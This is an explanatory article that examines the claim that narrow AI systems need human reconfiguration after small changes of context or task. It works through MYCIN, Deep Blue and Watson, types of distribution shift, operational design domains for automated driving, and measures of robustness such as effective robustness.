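# How Narrow AI Systems Cope with Changes of Context or Task

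## The claim that narrow AI needs human help when conditions change

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is AI built or trained for one task or a fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess, diagnosing blood infections or forecasting tomorrow's wind. It is usually contrasted with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle many kinds of problem, including ones its makers never foresaw. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did much to popularise the second term, which he used as the title of a 2005 book of research papers. In the book's introduction, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel described narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in a specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem proving. The word "narrow" in this sense is probably older. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked it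 up from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

Many people hold that narrow systems are good at their job only as long as the job stays the same. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, put this view most explicitly, in a section that reworks parts of an article he had written for the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia. If someone changes a narrow system's context or the specification of its behaviour "a little bit", he wrote, then "some level of human reprogramming or reconfiguration is generally necessary" for the system to keep its level of intelligence. Humans seemed to him quite different, because they adapt themselves to new goals and circumstances and carry over what they learned elsewhere. The claim breaks down into three premises:

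1. Small changes in context or task cause large losses of performance.
2. A human has to restore the performance.
3. General systems adapt by themselves.

Goertzel states the second and third premises outright and only implies the first, since nobody would need to reconfigure a system that kept nearly all of its performance. Any one of the three could be false while the other two hold, so they should be assessed separately. A speech recogniser that lost a third of its accuracy when the user bought a new microphone, but recovered without help after an hour of listening, would fit the first premise but not the second. A spam filter whose accuracy dropped by one percentage point, and stayed there until an engineer adjusted it, would fit the second premise but not the first.

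The claim is also worded more softly than people usually repeat it. "Typically" and "generally" make it a claim about most cases, so a single counterexample does not refute it. "A little bit" is not quantified, and "some level of" reconfiguration could mean moving one threshold or spending a year rebuilding. Goertzel offers the claim as a general observation, without an experiment or citation. He also says that people do not have unlimited generality and that any real system will be unacceptably slow at learning some things. In the 2005 book, Pennachin and Goertzel had given an example of people losing competence when only the context changes. Most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is set in a familiar social situation. So the third premise makes most sense as a claim that general systems cope better than narrow ones, though they may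 still lose some competence.

### How a model learns, and what a test score covers

Most narrow systems now in use are learned models. A model in this sense is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, of which there may be a handful or many billions. To train one on examples, engineers collect pairs of an input and a correct answer, say a photograph of a mole and the word "benign" or "malignant". A training program runs the photographs through the model, compares the outputs with the correct answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Then it does this again, many thousands of times. In symbols, given $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error

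$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

small, where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$ and $L$ measures how far that output is from the right answer.

For some tasks, nobody can write down the correct response to every situation. In a video game, for example, anyone can see the final score, but it is hard to say which button was right at a given moment. Engineers use reinforcement learning for such tasks. The model acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. This training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

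Under both methods, the parameters reflect which situations occurred in training and how often each occurred. The range and frequency of those situations is the training distribution. The formula above does not penalise a model for how it would handle kinds of photograph that never appeared in training, and mistakes on rare kinds add very little to the average.

A model can memorise its training examples, so engineers keep some examples back and test on those. This is a good check against memorisation, but the held-back examples normally come from the same pool as the rest. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 99 in 100 of the mole photographs come from one brand of camera and 1 in 100 from another, and that the model is right 99% of the time on the first brand and 50% on the second. Its test score will be 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 98.5%. That score is correct for this mixture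 of photographs, but a clinic that has only the second brand will get 50%.

A narrow system's score is a good guide to how it will perform in familiar conditions. Kriuk (2026) counts this predictability among the real strengths of narrow systems in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, and points out that regulators in medicine, finance and transport need to be able to bound a system's error rate on a defined distribution. The monograph is independently published and reports no experiments of its own. The bound on the error rate no longer applies when the distribution changes.

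Engineers usually freeze a model's parameters before they release it, so a released model is usually not learning in the sense just described. Its behaviour can still vary a lot. A thermostat is a simpler example, since it responds to temperature all day by a rule that may never change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates training, which changes a language model's parameters, from what happens after release, when a user's instructions or a few worked examples change the model's outputs but not its parameters. Researchers call the second process in-context learning. Its effects do not become lasting knowledge in the model, although the software around it may store the exchange and supply it again later.

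### MYCIN, Deep Blue and Watson

The complaint about narrow systems is older than the success of learned models. It was already current in the days of expert systems, programs in which programmers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules. Such a program has no training distribution. The cases its designers thought of play that part instead. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, took as his main example MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. (John McCarthy was one of the founders of AI research.)

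MYCIN asked the physician a controlled series of questions about the patient, the symptoms, the laboratory results and the suspected organisms, then recommended a course of antibiotics. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action, and the program carried out the action if the facts on file matched the pattern. When used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial disease. McCarthy still called MYCIN and similar programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated and usually failed to recognise their own limits.

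Legionnaires' disease was one of his cases. Scientists came to understand the bacterium that causes it only after MYCIN was completed, and the program returned "unrecognized response" when a user entered the name of a new bacterium. This loss of competence was visible and contained, since MYCIN could still do everything it could do before. The failure with cholera was worse. When a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before then. The recommendation looked like any other, so nothing would have alerted a careless user that the program needed repair.

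McCarthy also considered new questions about the same patient. A hospital administrator could not ask MYCIN when the patient would be ready to go home, and a doctor could not ask it what would happen if he gave penicillin. The program's rules led from findings to a treatment, and nothing in it predicted what the treatment would do. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program. For the user, such a question is a small change of task, but for MYCIN to answer it, a programmer would have had to add a kind of knowledge the program lacked.

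McCarthy's examples only suggest that the first premise is true, because they don't show how often such cases would have come up on an ordinary ward. His account gives mixed support to the second premise. A human did have to update the program to cover new bacteria, and some of the experts he asked thought MYCIN would be ready to sell if its database could be kept current. But in the cholera case, he expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treating and to look elsewhere for how to do it. The physician would then be working around the gap without changing the program, a kind of human help that Goertzel's sentence leaves out.

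In the discussion after the lecture, McCarthy gave a reason why a small change might need a large repair. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program learned the best values for its numerical parameters from experience. But some desirable play depended on recognising a certain kind of strategic situation, and no setting of those parameters could produce it, so more practice would not have helped. McCarthy concluded that a program can learn a change in behaviour only if it can represent that change internally, and that simple changes in behaviour ought to have simple representations. There was no theory of how to arrange this, and so, he said, "Present methods of changing programs amount to education by brain surgery." If he was right, a request that differs "a little bit" from the old one, even by one word, can still require a rebuilt program.

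The surgical comparison reappeared in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which had Goertzel among its twelve authors. The paper discusses two famous IBM machines. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but could not readily apply that skill to any other kind of problem without substantial human reprogramming. Watson, a question-answering system, had beaten two all-time champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Moving its technology into insurance or call-centre support would take significant reprogramming and human scoring of relevant data, which the paper likens to operating on a person's brain each time that person faces a new sort of task. Adams, Arel and colleagues accept that education would be needed in any case, as it would for a new employee, but object to the need for anything beyond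 it.

These examples support the second premise, but only for big changes. Moving from a quiz show to an insurance office is more than "a little bit" of a change. Adams and colleagues also mention that Watson wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered, but that error involved no change of conditions, because it happened in the quiz IBM had built Watson to play.

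### Three meanings of "narrow"

The second premise is either a finding or a truism, depending on which of at least three current definitions of "narrow" is used. These definitions mostly classify simple devices the same way but differ on language models.

| "Narrow" means | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language model that a user adapts with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| built for one task or a few | narrow | narrow | not narrow, if each kind of request is a separate task |
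| closed in scope | narrow | narrow | narrow, at least for the models of 2023 |
| adapted by humans from outside | depends on what "behaviour" means | narrow when the rules of chess change | narrow, if a prompt is an outside intervention |

The most familiar definition of narrow AI is based on the number of tasks a system can do. Kriuk cites the standard textbook definition, intelligence confined to a single task or domain, and objects that a modern language model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code, so calling all of this the single domain of "language" makes the word "domain" meaningless. One could also argue that such a model does only one task, continuing a text, while a chess engine does several, since it chooses moves, scores positions and finds forced mates. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) attributes the problem to how tasks are counted, because two theorists may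 describe the same task differently. As a possible remedy, it considers treating two tasks as distinct when the mathematical description of one cannot be reduced to that of the other, though somebody still has to choose the descriptions.

Goertzel defines a narrow system as one whose intelligence is tied to a specific set of tasks, which cannot generalise to contexts "qualitatively very different" from those it has seen or interpret its tasks flexibly in the light of the wider world. This definition does not depend on how many tasks the system can do. He calls language models "closed-scope" rather than "narrow". The scope of a model like GPT-4, he says, is broad compared with any individual human mind, but it is still a subset of the tasks that people have exemplified on the internet, and a prompt selects a task within that scope without enlarging it. The limits of the scope are hard to find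 in practice, because finding them requires knowing what the training text contained. Goertzel was writing about the systems of mid-2023 and warned that particular abilities would probably have advanced by the time anyone read him, so his conclusions may not apply to later models.

Part of the first premise follows from this definition, because "closed-scope" means that a system fails in *very* different contexts. Goertzel's claim, however, is about slightly different contexts, and the definition does not settle whether a closed-scope system fails in those.

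Kriuk defines narrowness by who changes a system rather than by what the system can do. By his Definition 2.1, a system is narrow with respect to a deployment context if, for any change in that context that requires the system to behave differently, a human makes the adjustment from outside and the system does not make it itself. A very capable system can therefore be very narrow. Kriuk adds that a system needing a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one needing ten. Narrowness thus comes in degrees, so the "any" in the definition cannot be quite literal.

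This definition is hard to apply to the thermostat. When a cold front arrives, the boiler runs longer without anyone touching the controls. If "behaviour" means what the thermostat does from hour to hour, it has adapted to a new context by itself and is not narrow with respect to the weather, which is an odd conclusion. If "behaviour" means the rule that links temperature to the switch, the cold front required no change, and the definition applies only when, for example, the owner wants 18 degrees instead of 21 and turns the dial. The second reading seems better, but it requires a distinction between a system's passing state and its program. Goertzel (2011), in a paper on self-programming, found that distinction hard to draw in general, because learning itself modifies internal state. The definition is easier to apply to the chess engine, which answers an unfamiliar opening unaided but needs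 a programmer to rewrite the part that generates legal moves if the rules of chess change.

Whether a language model counts as narrow depends on how one classifies prompting. Kriuk counts it as human adaptation and concludes that most such models are narrow: "The human is the adaptation mechanism." Yet his earlier definition of adaptive systems lists in-context learning as a way a system reconfigures *itself*. When a user types three examples of a new format and the model returns a fourth item in that format, the exchange involves both prompting and in-context learning. If prompting counts as human adaptation, then so does a manager explaining new rules to an employee, but nobody would call the employee narrow for changing her work in response. It seems more sensible to distinguish a prompt that only states what the user now wants, which any agent would need, from one that the user keeps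 rewording until the output is right.

Whatever one decides about prompts, Kriuk's definition cannot be used to test the second premise. Under that definition, the premise becomes "systems that only humans adapt need humans to adapt them", which no experiment could refute. A system that recovered by itself would not count as narrow, so it could not be a counterexample. Evidence can still show how many systems fit the definition and how often people have to step in.

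Kriuk imagines a solver for partial differential equations that chooses its own step size, grid and basis functions for each problem, but can do nothing else. It is narrow if narrowness means performing few tasks or having a closed scope. It would be a counterexample to the second premise under either of those definitions, because it adapts without help. Under Definition 2.1, however, it is not narrow with respect to the equations it can handle.

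The third premise has the same weakness if "general" already means "adapts by itself". Adams and colleagues come close to defining it that way. Their first requirement for general systems is that new tasks must not require reprogramming, and they specify that the agent, not the programmer, must make any change of structure. A fair test of the third premise would have to select general systems by some other criterion, such as the breadth of what they learned from, and then check whether they adapt.

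## Changes of context and changes of task specification

Goertzel's claim covers changes to either a narrow system's context or the specification of its behaviour. The context is the conditions in which the system works: its inputs, surroundings and users, and how the world responds to it. The task specification is what people want from the system, including the goal, rules, definition of a correct answer and form of the output. A clinic changes the context of its mole classifier when it buys a new camera, and changes the task specification when it decides that doubtful moles should count as malignant.

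*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026), a conceptual guide for students and engineers, similarly distinguishes the user, who defines a system's tasks, from the environment, on which the system acts. In a self-driving car, the user is the passenger, who names a destination, and the environment is the road network, with its traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. The user can also be part of the context. A passenger with an unfamiliar accent who names an ordinary destination changes the car's inputs but not its task.

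### Three kinds of shift in prediction

A system that predicts receives an input $x$ and should return the correct answer $y$, which researchers call the label. The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ gives the probability of each combination of input and label. There are two ways to split it into factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how common each input is, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is for a given input. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three standard kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed while another changes. The examples in the table are invented.

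| Shift | Stays the same | Changes | Example with a blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | More patients with high readings come in, but a given reading means the same risk as before. |
| Label shift | $P(x \mid y)$ | $P(y)$ | The disease becomes rarer, but ill patients have the same readings as before, and so do healthy ones. |
| Concept shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | The same patients come in, but doctors redraw the line between ill and healthy. |

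("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the data come from several groups whose proportions change. For example, a clinic may own only a brand of camera that was rare in the training data.

These shifts often occur together. If a hospital opens a branch in a district where the disease is rarer and the patients are older, both $P(y)$ and the readings within each group may change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is not enough for common applications, and analyses cases in which one follows the other.

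*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Suppose a clinic sees more high readings this month and has no confirmed diagnoses yet. If the disease has spread (label shift), a patient with a middling reading is more likely to be ill than a month ago. If another hospital has started referring patients with high readings (covariate shift), that patient's risk is the same as before. Both explanations fit the readings, so the clinic has to find out why they changed or wait for the diagnoses.

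According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), concept shift is the hardest of the three for any model that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs. *Learning Neural Models* mentions an extreme case, in which the two labels of a yes-or-no task are swapped. Formally, only the distribution has changed, but the new task contradicts the old one, so a model that made no errors before the swap gets every case wrong after it.

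The division between covariate or label shift and concept shift does not quite match the division between changes of context and changes of specification, because concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, can be either. For example, if a virus mutates so that the same symptoms now point to a different illness, $P(y \mid x)$ changes even though nobody has changed what the system is supposed to do. A better test is to mark an old case again, with all its facts unchanged. If the correct answer is now different, the specification has changed. If the old answer stands and only new cases with the same readings have different answers, the context has changed.

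### One diagnostic test in two clinics

Label shift can do a lot of damage without altering the system at all. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which means that it comes out positive for 90% of ill patients and negative for 90% of healthy ones. It moves from a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease to one where 2% do. For every 1,000 patients, the results are as follows:

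| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a positive result | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 69% | 16% |
| Share of negative results that are correct | 97% | 99.8% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 90% | 90% |

The classifier is the same in both clinics, and a positive result multiplies the odds that a patient is ill by 0.9/0.1, or 9, in either one. At 20% prevalence, the odds are 1 to 4 before the test and 9 to 4 after it, which is a 69% probability of illness. At 2% prevalence, the odds are 1 to 49 before the test and 9 to 49 after it, which is a 16% probability.

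Whether the test has become less competent depends on which measure in the table one uses. Overall accuracy is unchanged, and negative results are slightly more trustworthy. But a doctor who still treats everyone with a positive result would now treat five healthy people for each ill one. The unchanged accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since a program that called every patient healthy would be right 98% of the time in the second clinic. Someone who knows the new prevalence can adjust for it, for example by raising the threshold at which the test counts as positive.

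The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both clinics, so that $P(x \mid y)$ does not change. If the second clinic also sees its patients at an earlier stage of the disease, those who are ill may have weaker signs. Sensitivity would then drop below 90%, and the change would no longer be a pure label shift.

### Systems that act

A joint distribution of inputs and labels is a poor description of a system whose own actions affect what it sees next. Researchers usually describe such a system with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$ the world can be in, a set of actions $a$, a starting distribution over states, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. If the agent sees only part of the state, say through a camera, the description also needs a function from states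 to observations. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A change of context alters the observations, the starting states or the transitions (also called the dynamics). For a robot vacuum, dust on the lens changes the observations, a new charging corner changes the starting state, and a thick carpet changes the dynamics. A change of task specification alters the rewards, the rules or the permitted actions. The owner might start to care more about noise than dust, want the job finished within twenty minutes, or ban the robot from the nursery.

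A change of task specification and a change of context affect a frozen policy differently. If only the reward function changes, the robot behaves exactly as it did before, because the policy chooses actions from the robot's observations, and these do not include the reward. The robot earns a different score, but its failure at the new task may look like a flawless performance of the old one. Its engineers could work out the loss by rescoring old recordings, without running new trials. If the context changes, the robot's behaviour can change too, since one slip on the carpet may take it to a position it never reached in training, where its next action is even worse. The engineers then need new trials to measure the loss.

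### Hard cases

**A new definition of sepsis.** A hospital might use a model to flag sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and then adopt a new definition of it. The old definition required an infection, a fever and a fast pulse, and the new one also requires a failing organ. The switch doesn't change the patients, so $P(x)$ stays the same, but $P(y \mid x)$ changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* associates concept shift with classes that people define relative to some frame of reference, and sepsis is such a class. This is a change of specification, because a patient whom doctors correctly recorded as septic under the old definition may not count as septic under the new one.

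A change of task specification may also lead to a change of context. The new definition of sepsis gives doctors a reason to order more tests of organ function, so after a few months the records that the model receives may look different too. Whether the task specification changed at all depends on how the hospital worded its original request. If it had asked for a model that flags "whatever the current guideline calls sepsis", the request would be the same after the switch to the new definition, and the change of guideline would be a change of context. Either way, a frozen model that cannot read guidelines will be wrong about the same patients.

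River Raid is an Atari game in which the player flies a jet along a river and shoots at targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on altered Atari games, including a version of River Raid in which the jet can fire only when it meets an unavoidable obstacle. A person would call this a new rule about permitted actions, which belongs to the task specification. What changes for the agent depends on how the game enforces the rule. If the game disables the gun, the dynamics change, and the agent will soon be flying among enemies that it would previously have destroyed. If the game deducts points for each forbidden shot, only the reward changes, and a frozen agent will play just as before and lose points.

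So the mathematical description depends on how someone implements a change, which may differ from the reason for it. It seems best to classify the change by its reason. If people want the restraint, the specification has changed, whatever mechanism enforces it, and if the gun is simply broken, the context has changed.

A client who used to order formal translations now wants casual ones. The source texts are the same, but a translation that was right last month would now be wrong. For a system that receives only the source text, this is a change of specification that never appears in its inputs. Another system might receive each text with a brief marked "formal" or "casual". Its input is the text and the brief together, and the right translation for a given input has not changed. "Casual" just appears more often, which is a covariate shift, so the client's change of specification reaches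 this system as a change of context.

A single event can change both the context and the task specification. Suppose a company moves its self-driving cars from France to Britain. The context changes because other vehicles approach on the other side, which alters the observations and the dynamics. The task specification changes because the rules now require the car to keep left. Comparing performance before and after the move can't separate the effects of the two changes. That would require changing one at a time, perhaps in a simulator.

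### How small is "a little bit"?

The first premise is that small changes cause large losses, so it requires a measure of the size of a change. At least three measures are possible, and they give different results.

One could measure the distance between the old input and the new one, for instance by how much their pixels differ. In Space Invaders, Blüml and colleagues moved the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, a change that is "often not even noticeable by humans". But pixel distance can be badly misleading. In a grey photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 255, brightening every pixel by 10 produces a Euclidean distance of 10,000 from the original, though the two photographs look nearly the same. Blacking out a white spot of 10 by 10 pixels produces a distance of only 2,550, even if the spot showed a tumour.

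Changes of specification often have size zero on this measure, because a new definition of sepsis, for example, doesn't change any inputs. A change of size zero can then cause a loss of any size. This makes the first premise trivially true, since the same can happen with any system, including a doctor who hasn't been told about the new definition.

Another approach is to compare whole distributions. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under the two distributions. It ranges from 0 to 1. For the joint distributions of readings and diagnoses at the two clinics, it is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. A frozen model's accuracy cannot fall by more than this distance, because "the model's answer is correct" is itself an event. So if change is measured by total variation distance and performance by accuracy, a small change can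 cause only a small loss, and the first premise is false.

This limit does not apply to other measures of performance. The share of positive results that were correct fell by 54 percentage points between the two clinics, three times the distance. As another example, suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients met the old definition of sepsis and that 5%, all from the same group, meet the new one. The distance is 0.05. A model that was perfect under the old definition is now 95% accurate, but half of its alarms are false.

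In the shields example, if the altered game never produces a screen identical to one from the original, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible and the same as for a different game. Optimal transport avoids this by treating the two distributions as piles of earth and measuring the least work needed to turn one into the other, so a shift of one pixel takes little work. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses a version of it to measure shifts in the inputs. The same calculation pairs old inputs with new ones, and the paper then compares the label probabilities within each pair to measure the change in $P(y \mid x)$ separately. A direct comparison would need inputs that occur both before and after the change, and there may not be any. Under this measure, the first premise can be true or false, and experiments are needed to find out which. But the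 work depends on how one measures the distance between two inputs, so the problem with the tumour and the brightness returns.

The remaining way to measure a change is by human judgement, which is probably what Goertzel had in mind. This could mean how different the change looks to a person or how well a person copes with it. Blüml and colleagues used the second measure and counted an altered game as a simplification if people's scores held steady or rose. The two measures can disagree with each other and with how much the change affects the system. If someone replaces the pieces on a chessboard with bottle caps, a human player will struggle to remember which is which, but nothing changes for a chess engine that receives moves as coordinates such as "e2 to e4".

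How well people cope with a change is a sensible yardstick, but under it the first premise means that changes people handle well cause large losses in narrow systems. This already compares narrow systems with people, the standard example of general intelligence, so evidence for the first premise is also partly evidence for the third. It would be a mistake to count the same result twice. The yardstick also depends on which people one picks, since a beginner and a champion will not find the same changes easy.

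### Operational design domains

Developers of automated driving can partly avoid the question of what counts as a small change by specifying in advance the conditions for which they build a system. *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, calls these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. They can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. One example in *J3016* is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along a prescribed route. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard, sets out a hierarchy of conditions and a format for writing an ODD.

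SAE International distinguishes the operating conditions from the system's role, which it expresses as a level from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 has to give both, and SAE International calls the pair a usage specification. This is close to the distinction between context and task, though the level covers only one part of the task, how the system and the human share the driving. Neither the conditions nor the level includes the choice of destination, and *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the technically equivalent international edition, excludes it from the driving task.

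A system's ODD is useful only if the system can tell when it is about to leave the ODD. Guidance from the University of York requires a vehicle to detect when the defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. MYCIN had no such ability when it recommended tetracycline for cholera. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 motorway feature needs visible lane lines. If they fade briefly, it continues by using a digital map or the vehicle in front. If they stay faded, it alerts the human, who must take over. A Level 4 system would have to stop the vehicle safely by itself if nobody took over. Handing over control and stopping both limit the harm, but they don't restore the lost competence.

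A system may still be competent outside its ODD. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the Level 3 systems on sale in Germany worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and, until manufacturers recently raised the limit, at up to 60 km/h. A car that sped up with traffic from 59 to 61 km/h would have left its ODD, but the system could probably still have driven competently. SAE International notes that manufacturers may also draw the boundary for business reasons, such as managing risk. Narrow boundaries can make a system less attractive to buyers, and S&P Global attributes part of the weak demand for these systems to how often they switched themselves off.

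Conversely, a system can fail inside its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International describes a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD and cannot find a way around them until a remote worker sends it a new path. No list of operating conditions can rule out every unfamiliar situation. A system's level reflects what its manufacturer intended, so SAE International would not reclassify a Level 5 system at a lower level because it met a road it could not drive.

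Level 5 has no ODD limits, but this means only that the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive in its region of the world, which excludes floods and white-out snowstorms. The first global rules for automated driving, which a United Nations body adopted in June 2026, also use a human standard. According to UN News (2026), they require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human.

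## How robustness to such changes is measured

There are several ways to calculate how much competence a system loses after a change of a given kind and size, and they can rank the same systems in opposite orders. For example, hypothetical system A labels 90% of photographs correctly in familiar conditions and 60% after a change, while hypothetical system B falls from 60% to 55%. In the table, $a_1$ is accuracy before the change, $a_2$ is accuracy after it, and $c$ is the accuracy of a program that guesses.

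| Measure | Formula | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after the change | $a_2$ | 60% | 55% | A |
| Absolute drop | $a_1 - a_2$ | 30 points | 5 points | B |
| Share retained | $a_2 / a_1$ | 67% | 92% | B |
| Share retained above guessing | $(a_2 - c)/(a_1 - c)$ | 25% | 50% | B |

The last row assumes two equally common labels, so that guessing is right half the time.

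System A is more accurate than System B both before and after the change, so a clinic choosing between them should buy System A. But System A is the one that fits Goertzel's first premise, because it lost a third of its accuracy while System B lost very little. The first premise therefore has to be tested with a measure of loss, even though a buyer may care more about the accuracy that remains. However, measures of loss favor weak systems. A program that guesses, for example, retains all of its accuracy because it has no competence to lose.

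When accuracy starts near 100%, the absolute drop and the share retained can both look harmless even though the change matters a great deal. A system that falls from 99% to 98% has lost one point and kept 99% of its accuracy, but it now makes twice as many mistakes.

Guessing has no fixed score in a game, so Blüml and colleagues ran an agent that pressed buttons at random in both the original and altered Atari games. They then subtracted its average score in each version from the trained agent's. This matters when a change makes points easier to collect. Suppose a trained agent scores 100 in both versions, while the random agent scores 10 in the original and 80 in the altered one. The trained agent's lead over random play shrinks from 90 to 20, even though its raw score is unchanged.

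An average over all cases can also hide a collapse in some of them. Worst-group performance is the accuracy on whichever group of cases the system handles worst:

$$\min_{g} a_2^{(g)},$$

where $a_2^{(g)}$ is accuracy after the change within group $g$. For example, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested models that classify satellite images. The training images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and each model's score was its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst.

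The result depends on how the experimenters choose the groups. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example with coloured handwritten digits. In most groups the colour indicated the right label, but in one it indicated the wrong label. Standard training methods did well on most groups and badly on the reversed one. When the researchers added another group with reversed colours, the worst result moved much closer to the typical one, because the models could now learn from examples of the reversal. Small groups also make the measure noisy. If a group has only 25 photographs and the system's true accuracy on it is 60%, chance alone will often move the result by 10 points.

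### Effective robustness

Models rarely start from the same accuracy, which makes their losses hard to compare. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, consider one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, although it ends up slightly less accurate. But perhaps every model that starts at 90% loses about 14 points. Judging whether a model's loss is unusual requires knowing how much ordinary models with the same starting accuracy lose.

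Effective robustness is the accuracy a model achieves under the shift beyond what its accuracy in familiar conditions predicts:

$$\rho(f) = a_2(f) - \beta\big(a_1(f)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy after the shift that one would expect from an ordinary model with accuracy $x$ before it.

Taori and colleagues estimated $\beta$ for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 78 models that researchers had trained on the standard ImageNet training set without any special method for improving robustness. They tested each model on the usual ImageNet test photographs and on a shifted set, such as ImageNetV2, for which other researchers had gathered new photographs by repeating the original procedure. Then they converted every accuracy $x$ to $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and fitted a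 straight line through the 78 points:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = m \cdot \operatorname{logit}(x) + b.$$

The conversion is useful because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely reduces them, and the first gain is correspondingly larger on the logit scale.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the fitted line has slope $m = 1$ and intercept $b = -\ln 3 \approx -1.10$. The shift then divides an ordinary model's odds of a right answer by 3. Suppose also that there are many possible labels, so even 33% is far better than guessing.

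- System A starts at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. An ordinary model would end at 3 to 1, or 75%. System A ends at 60%, so $\rho = -15$ points.
- System B starts at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An ordinary model would end at 0.5 to 1, or 33%. System B ends at 55%, so $\rho = +22$ points.

Effective robustness agrees with the absolute drop here, but the two measures can disagree. A model that falls from 95% to 85% loses 10 points, and one that falls from 60% to 40% loses 20. On the same baseline, ordinary models with those starting accuracies would have fallen to 86% and 33%. The first model ends 1 point below its baseline and the second ends 7 points above, so the second has the higher effective robustness despite its larger drop.

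A model with $\rho = 0$ may still have lost a lot of accuracy, because $\rho$ only shows how a model compares with its peers, and all 78 of the standard models were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test. So $\rho$ is a poor test of the first premise. It is better suited to the third, which concerns whether general systems lose less than narrow ones of equal skill.

A model treated to make it more robust can have high effective robustness and still perform worse than the untreated model. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare the treated model $f'$ with the untreated model $f$, and call $\tau = a_2(f') - a_2(f)$ the relative robustness. Some models had been trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. In a test on video, where the score depended on the worst prediction among neighbouring frames, their effective robustness $\rho$ averaged 6.7 points.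 But the treatment had lowered accuracy so much that $\tau$ averaged −8.5 points for models of one common design, which means the untreated versions labelled the video more accurately on average.

The method assumes that ordinary models lie close to a line. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to see how often they do. The limit that total variation distance places on a model's loss would have allowed the points to scatter widely, but on several shifts they fell almost exactly on a line (using a slightly different conversion than the logit). Across 1,060 models tested on newly gathered photographs of ten kinds of object, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line but not off it.

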